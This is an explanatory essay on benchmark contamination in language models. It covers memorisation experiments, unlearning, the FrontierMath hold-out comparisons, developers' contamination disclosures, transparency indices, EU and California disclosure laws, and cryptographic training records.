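Other cases are harder to classify. One test problem is the easy version of a puzzle about cutting a cake into triangles, and the training data contains the hard version. Spiesberger and colleagues count this as a duplicate because anyone who can solve the hard version can solve the easy one, but a teacher might consider the hard version good preparation for the test.

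They also discuss an objection to their whole project, that developers may want to train models on every common task, and that a model that has practised everything can still be very useful. They accept this, but reply that developers should then say clearly that the benchmark no longer tests how a model handles unfamiliar problems.

The right definition of a leak depends on what the score is supposed to show. List-flattening exercises in the training data don't undermine a claim that a model can write routine Python, but the cake game has to count as a leak if the claim is that the model can solve contest problems it hasn't seen before. For a research discovery, a loose definition can easily cover too much. It might count Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's published papers as a leak because they supplied the main idea, though any mathematician working on the problem would have read them.

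### Decontamination claims about closed models

*A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that researchers have no unified definition of contamination. A closed-model developer's claim to have removed a benchmark from the training data therefore means little unless the developer also gives the rule it used to find matches. If it correctly removed text that shared a run of 13 words with the benchmark, few long word-for-word copies should remain, but paraphrases and translations may.

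The developer also has to search every stage of training. OLMo 3's reinforcement-learning data contained copies of ZebraLogic, and the model's score on that benchmark rose from 28.4 to 32.9 per cent during that stage. Spiesberger and colleagues think the copies probably caused the increase. That is plausible but not certain, because the score had already risen from 18 per cent during the previous stage, where they found no copies.

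The OLMo team apparently made an honest mistake, and outsiders found it because they could search the data. If a closed model's training data contained the same copies, outsiders would have to rely on membership inference, which might miss them. Spiesberger and colleagues warn against concluding that OLMo is unusually contaminated. Leading companies train on larger collections, which probably contain more near-duplicates, and developers now often have models reword existing text for use as extra training data. If the original text includes a test question, the model can produce several paraphrases of it that an n-gram filter won't catch.

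## Training models with and without a text

Finding a test item in OLMo's training data doesn't show whether the model needed to see it to answer correctly. To find out, researchers have to train comparable models with and without the item and compare them.

### Counterfactual memorisation

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define the memorisation of a text x as the difference between two averages:

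mem(x) = average performance on x of models trained with x − average performance on x of models trained without x.

Suppose researchers train 20 models and put a test question in the training data of ten. Nine of those ten answer it correctly, and so do four of the other ten. The question's score is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. A question that nine models in each group get right scores zero, and so does one that no model gets right. In the 100-task example, the average score would be 0.75 − 0.40 = 0.35, which corresponds to the 35 memorised answers.

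Comparing only two models would be too unreliable for a single text, because chance differences in training can easily affect a model's performance more than one document does. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained 400 models, each on a random quarter of the same 2.1 million documents. Each document was in the training data of about 100 models and missing from about 300, so they could use the same 400 models to calculate a score for every document. They did this for three collections of text. The models had only about 112 million weights and were trained for 60 passes through their data, which encourages memorisation.

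The researchers measured performance by the share of tokens the models predicted correctly. A news report about a Texas student's suspension scored 0.28. Two pages from a stock-options website scored only about 0.04, because the site used the same template for every company, which the models could learn from other pages. Among roughly 38,000 news documents with near-duplicates, those with more near-duplicates tended to have lower scores (correlation −0.39).

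This makes a low score easy to misread. Suppose the ten models trained without the test question had trained on a paraphrase of it from a forum, and eight of them answered correctly. The score would drop from 0.5 to 0.1, although most of the correct answers might still come from memory. A low score shows only that the models didn't need that particular copy. To find out whether they needed to train on the answer at all, the researchers would have to remove every near-duplicate from the second group's data.

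### Planting a mathematics test

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, applied the method to MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems with written solutions. They trained a separate model for each combination of model size (34 million to 344 million weights) and number of copies of the test added to the pretraining data (0 to 3,162).

Adding up to ten copies of the test to the training data hardly changed the scores. With around 100 copies, about 2 per cent of the largest model's training data, scores rose almost to the maximum. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers in them, scores fell to almost zero, the same as for models that had never seen the test. The contaminated models had memorised solutions without learning to solve the problems.

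A single copy did affect the loss. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted a curve to the models' loss L on the test as the computing power C used in training increased:

L = E + C₀ × C^(−α).

As C grows, the last term shrinks towards zero, so E is the loss that a model would approach with unlimited computing power. For models trained without the test, E was 3.59. Almost every model trained with even one copy of the test had a lower loss, so the researchers describe a single copy as worth more than infinite computing power. That claim relies on extrapolating a curve based on five small models. Larger models trained on more mathematics would almost certainly get below 3.59 without seeing the test.

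The more reliable finding is that one copy has a measurable effect. Schaeffer and colleagues say this may contradict the weak membership-inference results of Hayes and colleagues. But the two findings may be compatible, because Hayes and colleagues tested single texts, and an average over 5,000 problems can reveal a much smaller effect.

Further training weakened the models' memory of the test solutions. The researchers trained some models on up to 16 times as much text, all of it new. The extra text lowered the loss on MATH for clean models and raised it for heavily contaminated ones. Fine-tuning on MATH's separate training problems also lowered the test loss for models that had seen fewer than ten copies of the test and raised it for those that had seen more. Yet in 14 of 17 cases, fine-tuning improved the models' predictions on altered problems they had never seen. The models were learning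 something general while forgetting the memorised solutions. An evaluator who saw only the test results might have concluded that fine-tuning had made the more contaminated models worse at mathematics.

The results also depended on temperature, which controls how often a model picks a token other than the most probable one. At a temperature of 0, it never does. Raising the temperature to 1 cut the scores of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40. Accuracy fell most on long solutions. For the largest model with 316 copies, it fell by about 45 per cent on solutions of up to 100 tokens and by almost 100 per cent on solutions of 400 tokens.

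A simple calculation shows why length matters. If a model has a 99 per cent chance of picking the memorised token at each step, its chances of reciting a whole solution are

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37 for 100 tokens, and 0.99^400 ≈ 0.02 for 400.

In the experiment, the chance varied because the models usually became more certain as a solution went on. With enough copies and a low temperature, a solution's length hardly mattered.

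Schaeffer and colleagues call high temperature a "truth serum" that separates memory from real ability. Their experiment can't fully support this, because the clean models could solve almost none of the problems and so reveal little about how high temperature affects a model that can reason. Such a model might recover from an unusual token by taking another route to the answer, or it might also make more mistakes.

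They also found that a widely used scoring program accepted only about 70 per cent of MATH's own reference solutions, so even a model that recited every solution perfectly would have scored no higher. They helped to fix the program in August 2025.

### Hubble's paired models

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) planted texts in the training data of larger models. They trained pairs of models with 1 billion or 8 billion weights on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of web text. For one model in each pair, they added book passages, biographies, chats and test questions, which made up at most 0.08 per cent of its training data.

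The researchers removed web documents that matched the planted texts, then randomly chose how many times each text would appear, from 0 to 256. The texts that appeared 0 times are a fair comparison group, without the differences in date and style that undermined many membership tests.

In the models trained on 100 billion tokens, one copy of a question was enough to raise accuracy on three of the tests, PopQA, HellaSwag and PIQA. The gains mostly didn't extend to other questions from the same test. On WinoGrande, where the model chooses the right word for a blank, the models did worse on planted questions in a new format than on questions they had never seen.

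Training on paraphrases of MMLU questions also had little effect, and Hubble's models couldn't answer the originals. Spiesberger and colleagues found that paraphrases sometimes raised scores almost as much as exact copies did, but they fine-tuned a more capable model on a concentrated set of problems, while Hubble's paraphrases were scattered through pretraining.

Biographies gave the opposite result. Models trained on paraphrased biographies could supply personal details in response to new prompts. After many repetitions, the 8-billion-weight model recalled more from a name alone when trained on paraphrases than when trained on exact copies. We therefore can't assume that rewording makes a leak harmless.

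Wei and colleagues also varied when the planted texts appeared in training. When the texts appeared only in the first quarter, a 1-billion-weight model showed no sign of having memorised them by the end. When they appeared only in the last quarter, the model memorised more than when they appeared throughout.

When the researchers ran standard membership tests on the largest model, the best AUC for MMLU questions was 0.58 after training on one copy and 0.94 after training on 16. A single copy can therefore be almost undetectable with these tests. It may still affect some scores, although the gains from single copies came from models trained on less text.

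### How much models forget

In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) added questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks to the training data and held out 10,000 others. They first had to remove many near-duplicates, because every benchmark contained questions that repeated others or gave away their answers. The table shows accuracy for two models trained on about 20 tokens per weight, known as the Chinchilla ratio.

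| Model | Unseen questions | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million weights | 42.2% | 48.1% | 56.9% | 96.5% |
| 1.6 billion weights | 52.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% | 95.4% |

Most recent models train on far more text than this, which gives them time to forget. In another experiment, the smaller model saw the questions only during a short period early in training. After training on five times the Chinchilla amount of new text, it did no better on questions it had seen 144 times than on unseen ones. *Train Once, Answer All* repeated this experiment and also found a lot of forgetting, but the effect of 144 copies remained statistically significant. Its researchers suspect that the groups of questions differed in difficulty.

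Bordt and colleagues then took a partly trained version of OLMo-7B and inserted four copies of four benchmarks as they continued its training. Accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on average. After 13 per cent of the remaining training, 87 per cent of that gain had disappeared.

Researchers used weight decay, a setting that shrinks a model's weights slightly at every training step, to estimate forgetting in models they couldn't afford to train. The shrinkage gradually erases the direct effect of earlier steps. They estimated that Llama 3 405B, Meta's largest model of 2024, has probably forgotten the first 10 per cent of its training data, and OLMo-7B the first 40 per cent. But early data can still influence the final weights indirectly, by shaping what the model learns next.

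These results are reassuring about a leak that happens once, early in pretraining. A popular benchmark is more likely to appear repeatedly, and Bordt and colleagues found the strongest effect for questions spread evenly through training. Forgetting also requires new text, since some of the memory remained when the researchers kept training on the same 100 million tokens. If a leak occurs in later training, as with OLMo 3's copies of ZebraLogic, there may be little training left to erase it.

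### A second model that can only guess

A model may also get an answer right because the answer is easy to guess from general patterns. Meehan, Bordes and colleagues (2023), in *Do SSL Models Have Déjà Vu?*, designed a test that separates such guesses from memory in image models. They split a collection of photos into parts A and B and trained a separate model on each. They then cut a piece of background, such as a patch of water, from a photo in part A.

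Each model turned this piece into an embedding, and the researchers inferred the main object in the original photo from labelled photos with similar embeddings. Both models might match the piece to a water bird, because these birds often appear near water. If only the model trained on part A matches it to a black swan, and the original photo does show one, that model has probably memorised the photo.

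A similar comparison would have helped interpret the SWE-bench result, in which models named the faulty file without seeing the code. A second model that knew Django well but had never seen the repairs would have shown how many files an expert could guess.

Training a second large model takes a lot of compute, and splitting the data leaves less for each model. Kokhlikyan, Jayaraman and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Déjà vu Memorization Efficiently*, replaced the second model with a predictor that needs less compute. One version was an ordinary image classifier trained to name the object from the background alone. Its average accuracy was close to that of the second models, so using it gives similar estimates of how much a model has memorised overall.

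The test is less reliable for individual photos. Kokhlikyan and colleagues compared six guessers, including three second models of the original kind, and found that the guessers agreed on only about 40 per cent of the photos. If the low-compute guesser misses a pattern that a second model would have learned, the test may count an ordinary guess as memory.

For models that match images with captions, the cheaper test also needs a public collection of captioned images. *Captured by Captions* (2025) points out that a collection similar enough to the training data may not exist. Evaluating a language model would add another difficulty, because any ready-made model used as the guesser might have trained on the same benchmark.

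### Filtering out a whole subject

A developer can also remove an entire subject from the data before training. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) proposes this as a safeguard for models whose weights are public, and argues that it resists tampering. If the filtering works, the model never learned the subject, so someone who wants it to have that knowledge has to teach it rather than recover it from the weights.

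Filtering a whole subject out of the training data removes too much to test for memorisation. If a developer filters out biology and the model then fails a biology exam, we can't conclude that an unfiltered model would have memorised the exam. The unfiltered model might pass because it has learned biology. Training only on older text has the same limitation, because the date limit removes a great deal besides the answers.

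A narrow filter, by contrast, may miss near-duplicates of the exam. An ideal filter would remove every paraphrase of the exam and keep all other biology text, but in practice developers have to accept either missing some paraphrases or removing some unrelated text.

### Why unlearning isn't the same as never having seen a text

Unlearning starts from a finished model, so it takes less compute than training a new one without the text. But it may only hide the memorised answers.

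*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) checked this by training unlearned models on some of the facts they were supposed to have lost and testing them on others. The extra training didn't include the tested facts, so a model that could suddenly supply them must have kept them in some form. The researchers measured this with a recovery rate:

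recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after the extra training ÷ accuracy of the original model after the same training.

For facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was above 88 per cent with every method they tried. They conclude that unlearning had hidden most of the information without removing it. The rate includes lucky guesses, so it can overstate how much was recovered. On a four-choice test where the original model scores 60 per cent, a model that guesses at random would have a recovery rate of 42 per cent, which is still far below 88.

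Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, found that training on even unrelated data could restore almost all of a model's earlier performance. Without any further training, simply rewording the questions or adding five worked examples to the prompt could raise accuracy on the supposedly forgotten material more than tenfold. An evaluator who tested only one form of each question might have missed this.

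Hubble allows a more direct check because it includes a model that never saw the planted texts. Wei and colleagues tried to make the largest model forget half of the texts it had seen 256 times while keeping the other half. None of the three methods they tested succeeded. All three moved the model closer to the one that had never seen the texts, but they also damaged its memory of similar texts it was meant to keep.

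An unlearned model's score can therefore be too high or too low. In the 100-task example, the true score without memory is 40. If the unlearned model scores 60, some of the memorised answers may have survived. If it scores 30, unlearning may have damaged skills the tasks require. Without the true score, the evaluator can't tell whether either has happened.

### The cost of a frontier-scale comparison

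The Hubble project used 200,000 A100 GPU-hours in total. Researchers usually estimate training compute as 6 × weights × tokens. By that rule, Llama 3 405B, trained on about 15 trillion tokens, took roughly 1,500 times as much compute as Hubble's largest model. A developer that wanted a comparable model trained without one benchmark would have to pay for that much compute again.

Hubble and a study by Bordt and colleagues used random assignment within a single training run, which is cheaper than training separate models with and without the text. Before training, the developer picks half of a benchmark's items at random and removes every copy of them it can find. Afterwards it compares the model's scores on the two halves. With 500 items and scores around 60 per cent, the margin of error for the difference is almost 9 percentage points either way, so only a large effect could be detected.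 With 5,000 items, the margin is about 3 points.

This design would miss any benefit that spreads from one half to the other, such as the practice effects that Spiesberger and colleagues found on MuSR. Near-duplicates that the search misses would also shrink the difference between the halves. The design can't settle a dispute about a single proof, because there is nothing to divide into halves. To settle that, a developer would have to train several models with the disputed conversations and several without them.

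We can't easily work out from the small models what a frontier model would have memorised. Larger models memorise from fewer copies, but more training text dilutes each copy and gives the model longer to forget. In the OLMo experiments, the model with 5.9 times as many weights needed about 5.9 times as many tokens to forget as much. To apply these findings to a commercial model, an outsider would need to know its size, the amount of training text, and how often and how late the test appeared in it.

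## What developers disclose and who can check it

Outsiders can't search the training data of a closed model, so they depend on the developer's account of it or on test items the developer never received. The mathematics benchmark FrontierMath involved both.

FrontierMath consists of several hundred original, unpublished problems, and the hardest can take specialists weeks to solve. Epoch AI announced it in November 2024. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved about 25 per cent of the problems, and Epoch AI disclosed that OpenAI had supported the project. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about OpenAI's support.

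In January 2025, Epoch AI explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI commissioned and owns FrontierMath's 300 core problems. OpenAI also had the solutions, except those to a 50-problem hold-out set that Epoch AI was still finalising. In a comment on the forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI added that OpenAI had made a "verbal agreement" not to train on the material. Another commenter, who had contributed problems, doubted that even a written promise would help much, because outsiders might have no way to check it and, in the commenter's experience, people often train on data without noticing.

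An OpenAI employee later said the company had not trained on FrontierMath data or used it to guide the development of o3. The second assurance matters because a developer can benefit from a test without training on it. *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle* raises the possibility that a company could use the problems to check a reward model, the system that scores a model's work during reinforcement learning.

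A developer could also use the test to choose between versions of a model. Suppose it has 20 versions that would each solve 40 per cent of problems like these on average, and it runs them all on the same 290 problems. If their results vary independently, the best of the 20 will typically score about 45 per cent. The developer could truthfully report that score and say that it never trained on the test.

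### What the hold-out set could show

If a model benefits from its developer having the solutions to some problems, it should do better on those problems than on equally hard ones whose solutions the developer lacks. Epoch AI has compared several OpenAI models' results on the two groups. Tier 4 is the hardest part of the benchmark, and Tiers 1–3 make up the rest.

| Model and problems | Solved, where OpenAI has the solutions | Solved, where Epoch AI holds them out |
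|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro, Tier 4 (at least once in two runs) | 3 of 28 | 5 of 20 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 5 of 28 | 10 of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

The first row comes from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. The second comes from its *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, which concludes that GPT-5.2 Pro showed "no evidence of over-fitting". The last two rows come from Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, where neither difference is statistically significant.

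Every model did better on the Tier 4 problems that OpenAI couldn't have trained on, but this doesn't rule out a benefit from access to solutions for the others. Access shouldn't make a model worse, so the held-out problems may be easier. If the two groups were equally hard, chance would produce a gap as large as GPT-5.2 Pro's only about 3 per cent of the time. A difference in difficulty could hide the benefit of access. For example, access might raise a model's score on the other problems from 15 to 25 per cent, which would still be far below a score of 55 per cent on the held-out problems.

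Models from other companies could serve as a control, because those companies don't have the solutions. If those models show the same gap between the two groups of problems, the gap reflects a difference in difficulty. If they do even better on the held-out problems relative to the other problems, OpenAI's access to the solutions may have helped its models. Epoch AI could make this comparison because it tests other companies' models on the same problems.

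On Tiers 1–3, the 10-point gap is in the direction we would expect from a leak, but its margin of error is about 15 points either way, so the result is compatible with no benefit or with one of more than 20 points. If the gap were real and came entirely from access to solutions, GPT-5.4 Pro's overall score of 50 per cent would have been about 42 per cent without that access.

The hold-out set doesn't protect equally against every leak. In Tiers 1–3, OpenAI has the held-out problems and lacks only their solutions, so its staff could in principle have solved some themselves. In Tier 4, Epoch AI withholds the problems too, but it has to show them to a model to test it. It ran GPT-5.2 Pro through the ChatGPT website, so the problems passed through OpenAI's servers. Epoch AI guarded against this risk with a DeepSeek model, which it ran on another company's servers "for data security", according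 to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. There is no evidence that OpenAI collected the problems, but we have to rely on OpenAI's word that it didn't.

A hold-out set also can't keep a model from finding related published work. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the reasoning the problem was meant to test. The problem's author hadn't known about the preprint. This wasn't cheating, because Epoch AI allows models to look up papers.

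Readers have to take the original o3 score on trust more than the later ones, because OpenAI ran the test itself and the hold-out set wasn't ready. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, said at the time that he personally believed the score but that Epoch AI couldn't "vouch" for it until it had done its own evaluation.

### Corrected answers and unsolved problems

In June 2026, Epoch AI released a new version of the benchmark that addressed errors in 42 per cent of the problems, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). The errors offer another way to look for memorisation, because a model that had trained on a wrong reference answer might reproduce it. If OpenAI's models gave the old wrong answers more often than other companies' models did, that would be hard to explain by skill. The comparison with other companies is needed because some wrong answers are natural mistakes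 that any model might make.

In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI claims a score of 98 per cent on Tier 4. If that figure covers the held-out problems, the model must have solved nearly all of them, and OpenAI's access to the solutions to the other problems can't explain that. But comparing scores on the two groups is no longer informative when a model gets almost everything right.

When a benchmark uses unsolved problems, nobody holds the solutions. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduces a set of 68 Erdős problems that Thomas Bloom considered important and difficult, all open in August 2026. In the benchmark run, GPT-6 Astra solved two of them and four other models solved none. Astra solved three more in further attempts with larger budgets, but Epoch AI doesn't count these towards the score.

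Epoch AI argues that a model whose training data ends before August 2026 can't have learned a solution. That claim is a little too strong, because the Gemini study found published solutions to several problems that Bloom had listed as open. An overlooked paper is less likely for problems as prominent as these, but the training data could still include an unpublished draft from someone's chat history.

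As solutions appear, Epoch AI plans to drop the problems solved before a model's cutoff and compare models on the rest. It has published its code, budgets and numbers of attempts, and points out that AI companies have disclosed little about the experiments behind their own mathematical results.

### What a developer may not know

Even an honest developer may not be able to say whether a test's answers were in its pretraining data. Nobody can read 15 trillion tokens, so developers mainly rely on search programs, which find only text that fits their matching rules.

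*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes developers who also get training data by licensing text from publishers and online platforms, paying people to write new examples, and generating synthetic data with other models. A contractor who has to write 50 difficult questions may copy a few from a benchmark. A developer that trains its model on another model's answers may end up including test items that the other model had memorised, even if the developer never had the original file.

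Developers can lose the evidence of where a text came from when they strip out web addresses, merge duplicates and keep only the cleaned text. If a developer also de-identifies user data by removing names and account details, it may no longer be able to pick out one person's conversations. It could still search for distinctive sentences from a person's draft if that person supplied them, but it could not easily search for an idea that a model had since reworded into an exercise.

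For these reasons, a company can sincerely say that it "cannot rule out" a leak, as OpenAI did about Navier–Stokes. This uncertainty is also a reason to be cautious about a flat denial, unless the company explains what it searched and how.

### Contamination checks in system cards

Developers report some of their checks in system cards, the documents they publish with new models. Anthropic's November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5 describes filters for word-for-word copies, partial matches and canary strings, though Anthropic acknowledged that some test material had probably got past them. On one problem from the AIME mathematics competition, the model gave the right final answer after wrong intermediate steps. Anthropic treated this as a sign of contamination and advised caution about the model's high AIME score.

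This is useful evidence because it comes from a normal attempt at the problem. It isn't conclusive, since a model's written reasoning may leave out some of what led to its answer. Readers also can't use the warning to correct the score, because they don't know how many answers the model remembered. Anthropic's later corrections to its BrowseComp scores were more precise, but they concerned leaks through search, which are recorded in a transcript.

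A more informative system card would give the number of test items with a match in the training data, the rule for counting a match, and the model's score on the remaining items. This wouldn't separate skill from memory, since the remaining items may be harder or have undetected paraphrases in the training data. But readers could see how much of the overall score came from items with known matches.

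### The transparency index

Wan and colleagues' index scores 13 companies on 100 indicators, including whether each company measures and discloses the overlap between its training data and its capability tests. None did so adequately, not even IBM, which scored 95 out of 100 overall.

In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the average score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024, and training data was among the topics on which companies disclosed least. Part of the fall may come from the index itself, because the researchers changed the indicators that year and made several of them stricter. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74 per cent to 30 per cent. Some of the decline is clearly real, because a few companies stopped disclosing facts they had published earlier.

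A company can release a model's weights without being open about its data. DeepSeek scored 32 and Alibaba 26, although both publish weights. Anyone can run membership tests on such models with full access to the token probabilities, but they can't look up a document in the training data.

Even a perfect score on the data indicators might not help someone find a particular text in the training data. For several indicators, a company lists its five largest sources of a given kind, such as licensed or synthetic data. A benchmark of a few hundred questions is far too small to appear in such a list. The indicator that covers whether a third party has access to the data itself would help more directly.

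### Disclosure laws in the EU and California

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission issued a template for these summaries in July 2025 and has been able to enforce the requirement since August 2026. Developers have to name the large public datasets they used and list the web domains from which they collected the most text, generally the top 10 per cent. They can describe licensed data and user data much more generally.

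California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems to provide a "high-level summary" of the datasets used to build them. The summary must cover, among other things, the datasets' sources or owners, whether the developer bought or licensed any, and whether the data includes personal information or synthetic text.

Neither law lets a member of the public check whether a company trained on a particular document. Suppose a mathematician wants to know this about a proof she posted on her website. If the EU summary lists her domain, the company collected text from her site, but perhaps not the page with the proof. If the summary doesn't list it, her site may just be too small to be included. If she shared the proof only in a chat, she could learn at most whether the company trains on chats of that kind.

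The Commission can demand more information from a developer than the public summary contains. That could help an official investigation, but it doesn't give the mathematician a right to an answer. The summaries may still help show that test items were in the training data. If a developer names a public dataset, anyone can search it for test items, as researchers did with OLMo's data.

### Reasons for secrecy

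Developers have understandable reasons not to publish their training data. How a company chooses and prepares its data can give it an advantage that competitors would like to copy. User conversations may contain private information even after de-identification. Disclosure can also invite lawsuits. Anthropic settled one copyright case, Bartz v. Anthropic, for $1.5 billion.

Concerns about competitors and user privacy are better arguments against publishing training data than against answering questions about it. Disclosing that 40 of a benchmark's 500 items have a match in the training data gives competitors almost no useful information and exposes no user. A company could also let an independent auditor search the data and publish only the results. It would have to limit the number of searches, because someone who ran millions of them might reconstruct parts of the dataset.

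The legal risk is harder to avoid, since a confirmed match might give a plaintiff the evidence they need. But a company's wish to avoid lawsuits doesn't give anyone else a reason to believe its scores. A company that wants to keep the overlap secret can rely on newer or privately held tests instead.

IBM's score suggests that a company can disclose far more than most do and stay in business. The score is weaker evidence about the leading developers, because IBM sells mainly to other businesses, and companies that do so were the most open in the index.

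### Verifiable training records

An auditor who searches the data still has to trust that the developer handed over all of it. Cryptography can help with part of this problem. Before training, the developer calculates a hash of each document, a short code that changes completely if a single character changes. The developer then sorts the hashes, combines them into one final code and publishes it. The final code reveals nothing useful about the documents, but the developer can't change the set of documents afterwards without changing the code.

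To prove that a document is on the list, the developer only has to reveal its hash and the few others needed to recompute the published code. For a list of the 3.2 billion documents in OLMo 2's training data, about 32 hashes would be enough. To prove that a document is absent, the developer shows the two neighbouring hashes that its hash would have fallen between. This works only for exact copies. A version with one extra comma has an unrelated hash, so a proof of absence would not rule out near-duplicates.

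The published code also doesn't show that the developer trained on this list and nothing else. In 2023, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed a way to check this, which they call a proof of training data. The developer gives a verifier the data, the training code and a series of checkpoints. The verifier reruns some stretches of the training and compares the resulting weights with the next checkpoint. The verifier can also test whether each checkpoint does unusually well on the data it was supposedly just trained on, because models briefly overfit to their most recent training data.

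This would make it hard to lie about a large part of the data. A few undisclosed documents would be harder to catch, because the verifier reruns only some of the training and small hardware differences can keep the weights from matching exactly. A dispute over one proof could depend on just a few documents. The verifier must also see the data, which again raises concerns about privacy and trade secrets. Researchers have since worked on zero-knowledge proofs, which would let a developer prove that it followed the procedure without revealing the data, but these still take far too much computing power for the largest models.

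Developers would have to start keeping such records before training begins. They can't produce equally convincing ones for a model they have already trained, unless they kept the data, code and checkpoints.

For now, outside checks depend largely on how much access companies give evaluators. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI committed to having outside evaluators embedded in their companies. That commitment alone doesn't give the evaluators a right to search training data. If they can only use the models, they can run closed-book and membership tests under better conditions than other outsiders, but the results will be open to the same objections. If they can also search the data from every stage of training, they could count near-duplicates of a benchmark or look for a researcher's draft, and report the result without publishing the data. For a case like Navier–Stokes, they would also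 need to know how the company had used its customers' conversations in training.
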